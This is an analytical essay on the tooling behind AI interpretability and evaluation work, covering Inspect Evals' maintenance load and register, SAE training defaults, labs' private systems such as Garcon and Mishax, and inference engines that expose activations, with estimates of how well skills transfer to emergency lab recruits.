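Version 6 changed two defaults for training JumpReLU SAEs, which users can easily miss. In these SAEs, each feature has a threshold below which it counts as zero, and training adjusts the thresholds. The default starting threshold rose from 0.001 to 0.01, and the default for a related setting, the bandwidth, rose from 0.001 to 0.05. Someone who translates an old training script correctly but leaves these settings at their defaults will train a different SAE. If the results change, they may blame the data or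 the model.

The maintainers apologised for the inconvenience. Nobody seems to have counted the hours users spent on the change, but if 100 people each took two hours to update their code, the total would be 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's work.

### Inspect Evals in late 2025

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, has the most detailed records. Its team is separate from Inspect's. Jay Bailey, the technical lead of Inspect Evals, told a newcomer whose code he had reviewed that UK AISI had contracted the charity Arcadia Impact to maintain it, and that the developers worked remotely as contractors.

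In its funding request on Manifund, Arcadia Impact described a project whose users and contributors had increased steadily since January 2025. Arcadia Impact had asked UK AISI to raise the team from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0. But UK AISI's budget was tight, and a new rule required the contract to include 20% value-added tax, so the team got enough money for only 1.2 posts from September to November.

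Slow replies were already a significant complaint, so the team had set itself targets of giving a first response to every pull request and bug report within three days and answering follow-ups on pull requests within 24 hours. Based on these targets, it estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineers' work and would have fewer than 45. The estimate left out urgent requests and any further growth in demand.

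Arcadia Impact doesn't give the period for these hours, but a week is the only one that fits. At 37.5 hours a week, 1.2 full-time posts come to 45 hours. In the same request, Arcadia Impact also asks for funding for about three full-time posts, and the weekly hours it lists for six team members total 109 to 133, or roughly three posts.

People asking for money have an obvious reason to stress a shortage, and contributors gave more positive accounts in their supporting statements. One wrote that reviews usually came within 24 hours. Another, Anthony Duong, had received reviews of five out of six pull requests within three working days. But both described the service before the cut, and Arcadia Impact had asked for the statements to support its case.

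Arcadia Impact raised the $50,000 it wanted, bringing its budget for the three months to £90,000. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $10,000, and Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both could approve grants on the site themselves, and both wrote that a larger funder should take over. Arcadia Impact had warned that without the money it would have to cut either its management or its engineers, and that cutting engineers would stop most reviews and bug fixes.

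### Evaluations that stop working

An eval can stop working even if nobody changes it, because it depends on software that other people change. For example, Arcadia Impact reports that some evals stopped working entirely after a Hugging Face release numbered 4.0.0.

This was probably version 4.0.0 of `datasets`, Hugging Face's library for loading data, which stopped running loading scripts. These were short programs included with some datasets that told the library how to read the files. In *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError*, NelsonGc reported that the change stopped GAIA, a widely used test of AI assistants, from loading. Someone replied that the dataset's maintainer had no time to fix it but would welcome a fix from another contributor.

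A team in a hurry can go back to version 3 of `datasets`. That works until it also needs an eval written for version 4, because a Python environment can normally hold only one version of a library. The maintainers then have to update the older eval so that both work together. According to Generality Labs, Inspect Evals required at least version 4.8.5 of `datasets` by 23 November 2026. Hugging Face had already released *datasets 5.2.0* (2026) on 9 November.

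Complete failures are easy to see, but Arcadia Impact also warned that an eval may "start working differently, without being noticed" after a dependency changes. The manual checks include reading logs to confirm that a model failed because the task was hard and not because a tool was broken. Repeating these checks after each update would catch some of these cases, but Abbas and colleagues described this as a substantial burden and hoped to automate it.

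The collection also changes for other reasons. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September, required Inspect 0.3.261 or later, and version 0.30.0, released two months later, required 0.3.285 or later. The team also added support for Python 3.14, the newest version it lists, for all but one eval, whose dependencies don't work there.

### Two trade-offs and a register

By May 2026, Inspect Evals contained more than 120 evals, and its team decided that it could no longer maintain all new ones in a single package. *About the Register* attributes the decision to two conflicts.

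Stability conflicts with ease of use. An eval should always run with the same versions of its dependencies so that it gives the same results next year. But if every eval in one package fixes its own versions, their requirements clash and users can't install them together. Each eval could have its own container or Python environment, but that makes the evals harder to use and develop.

Quality also conflicts with accessibility. Users want evals they can trust, and the team knew no easy way to guarantee that except thorough checking. Requiring this for every submission demanded too much work from contributors, and the team couldn't keep it up as submissions grew. Arcadia Impact heard in feedback from eight staff at UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI that people who didn't trust some evals still ran their own checks, repeating work the shared collection was supposed to save.

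Since 8 May 2026, authors have kept the code for new evals in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals has listed it in a register. The author submits a small file with the eval's title, a description and the address of the code. The file also identifies one exact version, so later changes by the author don't affect users until somebody updates the entry. Users download that version and install its dependencies separately from those of other evals. The team took the idea from projects with the same problem, including Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, whose shared collection of packages had also grown too large to maintain.

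Inspect Evals reviews new entries mostly automatically. One program checks that the file is complete, the code is public and the eval doesn't duplicate an existing one. Claude then reads the code to confirm that it contains the test the author describes and to look for dangers, such as code that steals passwords or runs a model's commands without a sandbox. Authors can appeal a rejection, and maintainers can overrule Claude.

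Most quality checks no longer block an eval. The plan is to show users the results and let them decide what is good enough. An experienced evaluator can do this, but a newcomer may treat everything in the official documentation as equally reliable. Repairs also become less certain, because if a dependency breaks an eval in the register, the eval's author has to fix it and may have no more time than GAIA's maintainer did.

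### Contributions from strangers and from AI agents

The May rules still allowed anyone to submit a fix to an existing eval. By late September, the team accepted pull requests only from contributors it had already approved. The team asks anyone else who finds a fault to describe it and upload the Inspect logs that show it. The maintainers then decide how serious it is.

The notice gives no reason for the restriction, but AI coding agents probably contributed to it. An agent can write a plausible change in minutes, but a maintainer must still check whether it is correct. A log is also easier to assess than an unknown contributor's code, because it shows what the model did and how the eval scored it. Developers of Django, a popular tool for building websites, discussed a similar limit in *Limiting PR creation to "verified" contributors/collaborators*, where one participant worried about losing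 small, useful improvements from people who don't normally open a formal report first.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages contributors to use coding agents, on three conditions. A human has to review and test the code before submitting it. An agent may open a pull request only as a draft, which its user must read before asking for a review. And contributors have to answer human reviewers in their own words, because the maintainers "do not wish to converse with an AI" that isn't labelled as one.

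These conditions leave part of the checking to the contributor, who must understand the code to do it well. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some reason to doubt that contributors will manage this, since programmers who had used AI to learn a library were worst at finding faults. The guide tries to help by having agents record anything they are unsure about in a file for the contributor to read.

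AI also does some of the maintainers' work. A language model gives each pull request a first review, and Inspect Evals has instructions for agents to search old discussions and reviews and collect what they find in a shared knowledge base. A newcomer could then learn why the code looks as it does without asking the person who wrote it. The knowledge base should contain the scattered assumptions that make software projects hard to join, as long as people wrote them down somewhere.

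### A sudden influx

Tutorials and forums save mentors' time partly because newcomers take their questions elsewhere. Suppose an organisation takes on 40 newcomers, and each asks the maintainers one question a week that takes 15 minutes to answer. Answering them would take 10 hours a week, nearly a quarter of the 45 hours that Inspect Evals expected to have in late 2025. If five organisations did the same, their questions would take 50 hours, more than all the time available.

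Contributions would add to this. Assume that pull requests and bug reports both double, that each takes as long to handle as before, and that the hours needed therefore rise in proportion. The 68 hours a week become 136. A team with 45 hours could do a third of that, and even the three full-time posts that Arcadia Impact wanted, at about 112 hours, would not be enough. More generally,

hours needed = 68 × c × r

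where c is the number of contributions and r is the time each one takes, both relative to 2025. The table gives the hours needed per week.

| Contributions | Same time for each | One third less | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2025 | 68 | 45 | 34 |
| Twice as many | 136 | 91 | 68 |
| Five times as many | 340 | 227 | 170 |

If automatic reviews and coding agents halved the time per contribution, the maintainers could handle twice as many contributions in the original 68 hours. A fivefold increase in contributions, like the growth of the team in *AI 2027*, would still take 170 hours.

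The assumption of proportional load could be wrong in either direction. Newcomers make more mistakes than regular contributors, so their work probably takes longer to review. But part of the 68 hours may be spare time that allows quick replies in busy weeks, and a larger team needs proportionally less of it. Many new users would also report the same fault, which the maintainers only have to fix once.

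Paying for more maintainers would cost little compared with the rest of an emergency effort. Arcadia Impact budgeted £90,000 for about three posts over three months, or about £10,000 per person per month. At that rate, covering 136 hours of work a week would take about 3.6 people and cost £36,000 a month. Finding people who already know the code is harder, but Duong's experience is encouraging. Duong, the SAELens maintainer, had worried about learning Inspect's code too slowly. After seven months, the Inspect projects had accepted 56 of Duong's pull requests, and Meridian Labs had built two packages on Duong's work. But Duong had been working unpaid for five months while looking for long-term funding, which few people can afford to do.

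Under the rules of late 2026, an influx of newcomers would affect Inspect Evals differently. Most could not submit code, so they would send reports and logs, and those with a new eval would publish it themselves. This would protect the maintainers, but newcomers would lose the reviews that taught earlier contributors. Duong wrote that reviewers' suggestions had helped with learning, and the volunteer cohorts relied on the same kind of feedback.

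An organisation that expects to hire many people at once could therefore appoint one experienced user to answer their questions and pass on only the faults that need a maintainer. It could also pay an engineer to work on the library before the new hires arrive, so that the engineer has time to earn the maintainers' approval and can submit fixes as soon as the new hires find faults.

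## The labs' private systems: what is known and what carries over

TransformerLens and nnsight can't open a model without its weights, and the models that would most need study in an emergency probably belong to companies that keep theirs private. Many recruits would therefore have to work on a company's internal systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described parts of theirs. Some of the descriptions are years old, but they show roughly how much the private work resembles what newcomers learn on public tools.

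### Anthropic's tools

Anthropic built Garcon because its largest models didn't fit on one computer, and researchers could no longer just attach hooks in a notebook. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a server that runs the model on as many GPUs as it needs. A researcher connects from a notebook and sends short Python functions, which the server runs at named points inside the model. Each GPU has its own process. A lead process passes the request to the others, they all compute in step, and the server collects the results.

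The functions run on the server, so the server can return a small summary instead of huge arrays. For example, a function can find the texts that activate a neuron most strongly by keeping a running top ten while the model processes millions of examples. By the end of 2021, Anthropic used Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work, even on small models, because a server that was already running shortened the wait for a first plot. The code was only about 1,000 lines long but depended heavily on Anthropic's other systems, so Elhage and colleagues published the design and offered to advise other labs.

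Data later became as much of a problem as model size. SAEs need activations in random order, or they may learn patterns that come only from the order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes shuffling 100 terabytes (TB) of activations. At first, every job read the whole dataset and wrote out its own share of the shuffled data, which took days. If each job can hold 0.1 TB in memory, this method needs 1,000 jobs that read 100 TB each, or 100,000 TB in total. Anthropic switched to splitting the data at random into smaller piles, then splitting those again until each pile fit in memory. With 100 piles at each step, three passes are enough, and the jobs read only 300 TB. Someone who has only loaded trained SAEs through SAELens has not had to solve this kind of problem.

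The best evidence for 2026 comes from job advertisements. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, the team runs "a customized inference stack", and its projects include collecting petabytes (thousands of terabytes) of activations. Anthropic still lists Garcon as an example project, though that doesn't show how much of the 2021 design survives. Anthropic also describes engineering as a bottleneck, now that interpretability contributes to safety audits with deadlines.

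In August 2026, Anthropic advertised for an early member of a new infrastructure effort. The projects in the job posting, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, include a "hardened research environment" for experiments directly on frontier models' weights. The new engineer would help design and set up this environment, so it may not exist yet.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's interpretability team works in JAX, Google's toolkit for numerical computing, while the public interpretability libraries use PyTorch. Other people keep changing the code the team studies, so a separate copy with hooks added would soon be out of date, according to *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024). The team instead keeps a list of small edits, each of which finds a particular line of the model's code and swaps in a version that exposes an activation. The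 swap happens only in memory, so the original files don't change.

Google DeepMind's *Mishax* makes these tools public and includes an example for the company's open-weight Gemma models. It also lets researchers step through a model's run in an ordinary Python loop, reading or replacing one activation at a time.

Some PyTorch techniques don't work in JAX. The hand-written hook for the landmark experiment stored an activation in a dictionary called `saved`. When JAX compiles a function, it first runs the function with placeholders instead of real numbers, so the same hook would store a placeholder and later cause an error. The researcher has to make the function return the activation instead. A colleague can explain this in five minutes, but a newcomer working alone could spend an afternoon figuring it out.

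OpenAI's recent releases reveal less about what its researchers use every day. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced a visualiser that Neuronpedia had built with OpenAI for a small model trained on Python code. The model is a weight-sparse transformer, meaning most of its weights are zero, so fewer parts interact and they are easier to trace. Neuronpedia warned users that the work was not yet fully validated.

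### What the companies release

Most of the companies' interpretability releases are methods and trained networks for open-weight models. Anthropic's circuit-tracing library draws attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model took to reach an answer. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research. The original graphs explained the MLP steps in terms of features but not the attention steps. OpenMOSS, an outside group, has since added an explanation of the attention steps for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

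Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 is a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. A transcoder imitates an MLP using a few active features at a time. Neuronpedia's list of announcements, *The Residual Stream*, includes Gemma Scope 2 under January 2026, along with new collaborations with Anthropic and NDIF. A newcomer can explore work from several labs on Neuronpedia without installing anything.

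These releases don't show that employees run the same code on their company's own models. Petri is somewhat better evidence of shared tools, because Anthropic built it on Inspect. But Anthropic has its own sandboxing team, which builds isolated environments for its researchers, so a recruit may not use Inspect's sandboxes.

### Why fast engines hide activations

Companies serve their models through inference engines, programs designed to generate text for many requests as quickly as possible. The leading public ones are vLLM and SGLang. The companies' own engines are private but face similar hardware limits, so they probably use many of the same techniques. Several of these techniques break ordinary hooks.

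An engine saves time by processing tokens from different requests together. Suppose one user has just sent a three-token prompt while another is waiting for the next token of a long answer. A layer then receives four rows of numbers, three for the first user and one for the second. At the next step there may be two rows, or fifty if another user has sent a prompt. The landmark experiment read the sixth token from the end, but in an engine the sixth row from the end may belong to another user's text. Engines also split long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one document can arrive over several steps.

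Large models add another complication because their layers are split across chips. With eight GPUs, each one holds a slice of the MLP's weights and computes part of its output:

MLP(h′) = y₁ + y₂ + … + y₈

A hook on the first GPU captures only y₁ if it runs before the addition. After the addition, every GPU has the full result, so saving it on all of them produces eight copies. The interpretability company Goodfire studied Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It avoided partial results by saving activations just after the GPUs had combined their parts, as its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains.

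Engines also postpone some steps to merge them with later ones. A layer should return h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), but vLLM's Llama layers leave that addition to the next layer and return the pair (MLP(h′), h′). Khatri (2026) points out in *Undercurrent* that a simple hook that takes the first item therefore gets the MLP's output instead of the residual stream. The same `output[0]` habit caused trouble after the Hugging Face update, but this mistake is harder to catch because both arrays have the same shape and would pass a test that checks only shape. Khatri's library adds the two arrays and raises an error for any output format it doesn't support.

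Attention weights may never exist in the GPU's main memory at all. If S_c is the score for token c, its attention weight is

e^(S_c) / Σ e^(S_k)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the model can attend to. FlashAttention works through these tokens in blocks, keeps running totals, and discards each block's scores after using them. By the time it knows the full sum, most of the scores are gone. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, recover the large weights without storing everything. The sum only grows as more blocks arrive, so a token's provisional weight can only fall. Their program can safely drop any token already below a chosen threshold, and it checks the remaining ones at the end.

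Engines may also record a sequence of GPU operations, called a CUDA graph, and replay it without going back to Python, so an ordinary Python hook doesn't run during the replay.

The companies have overcome at least some of these obstacles. Blum and colleagues cite Google's use of probes (small classifiers that read activations) to detect misuse in its Gemini service, and Anthropic's tests of probes on real traffic. But exploratory research needs the freedom to change anything anywhere in the model, which is much harder to provide than a fast probe at one chosen point.

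### Public engines that expose activations

Until recently, outsiders who wanted speed had to modify an inference engine themselves. Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, about 33 TB after compression. At 100 tokens a second, collecting them would have taken almost a year. Goodfire modified SGLang to process 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten such machines could finish in about six hours.

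*vLLM-Lens* introduces a plug-in for vLLM that makes this kind of work more widely available. The code is published in the UK government's code repository. In one test, a 30-billion-parameter model generated 1,000 answers while each tool saved the activations from one layer. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's library and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. However, its developers ran the test on the cluster they had optimised it for, and a provisional version of nnsight matched its speed on a single GPU. The plug-in also works with Inspect, and its developers used it to run three lie-detection probes on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. It covers only the residual stream, so it can't replace TransformerLens for detailed work inside a layer.

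Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released on 31 August 2026, covers more of the model. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes 34 standard points for reading and changing activations, with the same names for every architecture from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. The tool builds on vLLM and powers Neuronpedia's own website. Its developers compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, and helped fix several errors they found in the other tools.

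Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on a large model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the demonstration on the same model finishes only about seven times as fast. Lin doesn't explain the difference, which is probably because throughput is the number of tokens per second across all requests, while the demonstration times one generation. A GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and an efficient engine uses each read for many requests at once.

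Suppose that interp-engine produces 70 tokens a second for one request and 4,000 for a large batch, while Hugging Face's library manages 10 and 100. One person waiting for one answer sees a sevenfold gain, and a team that fills the machine sees a fortyfold gain. The demonstration may also include work that a faster engine doesn't speed up. If such work took 12% of the original time and everything else ran 40 times as fast, the overall gain would be

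1 / (0.12 + 0.88/40) ≈ 7

A newcomer who tries one prompt at a time should therefore expect something closer to the smaller figure. The larger one matters more for jobs like collecting activations to train an SAE.

These engines may bring public work closer to what lab researchers do, but the field hasn't settled on one, and each has its own commands to learn. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presented another library in May, and Khatri's followed in November.

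### Training and closed weights

Faster public software does not give outsiders access to closed models, or to models during training. In its advertisement, Anthropic mentions an Interpretability Architectures project in which its interpretability researchers work with the team that trains its models. It gives no details, but such a project could presumably change a model's design to make it easier to study. Outsiders can train small models designed this way, like OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer, but few could afford to train one at frontier scale.

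Security adds delays that a library can't remove. A recruit needs permission to use the model weights and has to learn the rules for handling them, and perhaps for handling users' data too. A secure environment may also restrict which outside packages researchers can install, so even a recruit who knows the right public tool for a problem might have to do without it.

### What a recruit could carry over

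There seems to be no detailed account of anyone who trained on the public libraries and then settled into a lab. The best-documented move went the other way, when Nanda left Anthropic and built TransformerLens. He later joined Google DeepMind, but he was an experienced researcher by then, so his case is weak evidence about newcomers. The estimates below are therefore based on how the tools work, not on measurements.

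| Skill | Likely carry-over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments and understanding models | Most of it | A good comparison is the same in any software |
| Using a library's commands | Part of it | The ideas are similar, but names and toolkits differ |
| Running models across many chips | Very little | Public libraries and NDIF hide most of this work |
| Following internal procedures | Almost none | Recruits can learn them only at the company |

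A simple experiment shows why commands carry over in part. To test whether a neuron matters, a researcher can set its value to zero and see whether the answer changes. Adapted from the 2021 description, the code for Garcon is

```python
def switch_off(save_ctx, tensor):
    tensor[:, :, 123] = 0
    return tensor

point = rmodel.probe_points["layers.4.mlp.pre_activation"]
rmodel.forward(tokens, probes=[point.probe(switch_off)])
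```

and the code for TransformerLens, using its older hook names, is

```python
def switch_off(tensor, hook):
    tensor[:, :, 123] = 0
    return tensor

model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.4.mlp.hook_pre", switch_off)]
)
```

Someone who understands one version can read the other. The two are similar because Nanda modelled TransformerLens on Garcon. The resemblance may be weaker at other companies. Google DeepMind's loop in JAX looks quite different, though the experiment would be the same.

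AI coding agents can translate the commands, but they have probably seen far less of a company's private code than of public libraries. They can also fail on public code if it is poorly documented. The developers of vLLM-Lens found that agents struggled to reason about vLLM's internals but could add hooks to the much smaller plug-in fairly easily. A lab with clear internal documentation might therefore gain more from agents than from recruits who already know TransformerLens.

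Anthropic's hiring criteria suggest that some recruits could be useful without knowing the public libraries. For the research engineer post, the company asks for at least five to ten years of building software and requires no research experience. It lists PyTorch and JAX among the useful extras, but not TransformerLens or nnsight. The job is mostly infrastructure work, so these criteria don't show what Anthropic wants from people who design experiments. But they suggest that in an emergency a lab should recruit engineers who have run large computing systems as well as graduates of interpretability courses.

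The earlier break-even example gives a rough idea of how much carry-over a lab would need if newcomers already knew a public library. In that example, ten newcomers each spend four of their twelve weeks of ramp-up learning tools, and each takes a quarter of an expert's time.

| Tool learning that carries over | Ramp-up (weeks) | Net gain by week 12 (person-weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | −30 |
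| Half | 10 | −5 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 0 |
| All | 8 | 20 |

Recruiting people who learned on the public tools brings a net benefit within twelve weeks only if more than 60% of what they learned about tools carries over. Expecting that much to carry over seems optimistic for a lab whose systems differ as much from the public ones as Google DeepMind's do, and the calculation doesn't include any wait for access to the weights.

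### Whether labs should publish more

If labs published more of their systems, volunteers could learn them before an emergency, and outsiders could check the labs' work more easily. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and outside bodies tested the model, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the main safety results.

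Vishwarupe and colleagues propose public release by default, with confidential review for material whose release would raise security or misuse risks or help others build more capable models. If even confidential review is impossible, researchers would have to make weaker claims. The proposal covers the evidence behind published papers and wouldn't oblige a company to release its research tools. It would also create a small onboarding problem, since confidential reviewers might have to learn a lab's systems quickly.

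The best-documented argument against releasing the tools themselves is the work involved, especially in maintaining the code after publication. Garcon was short, but Anthropic would have had to separate it from its other systems and then support users whose systems were different. Google DeepMind did release Mishax, but a catalogue of open-source projects recorded only 19 changes to its code and no numbered releases.

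The security and capabilities arguments are harder to assess from outside. Code that reads frontier weights could show an attacker how a company stores and protects them. An engine that runs a huge model quickly is also commercially valuable, whether or not it exposes activations, and a rival could use it to serve or train its own models. These arguments apply mainly to the engine, and much less to the commands that researchers type.

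A lab could therefore publish its commands without the system that runs them. Garcon already kept the two separate, since researchers wrote short functions in a notebook and the server managed the GPUs. The lab could release a practice version that accepts the same commands but runs a small open-weight model on an ordinary computer. Recruits could learn it before they had clearance, and it would reveal little about the lab's own models. Someone would have to update it whenever the internal commands changed, but that is much less work than supporting the whole system. The developers of vLLM-Lens are already working on a Garcon-style interface, which could give newcomers similar practice even if no lab takes part.
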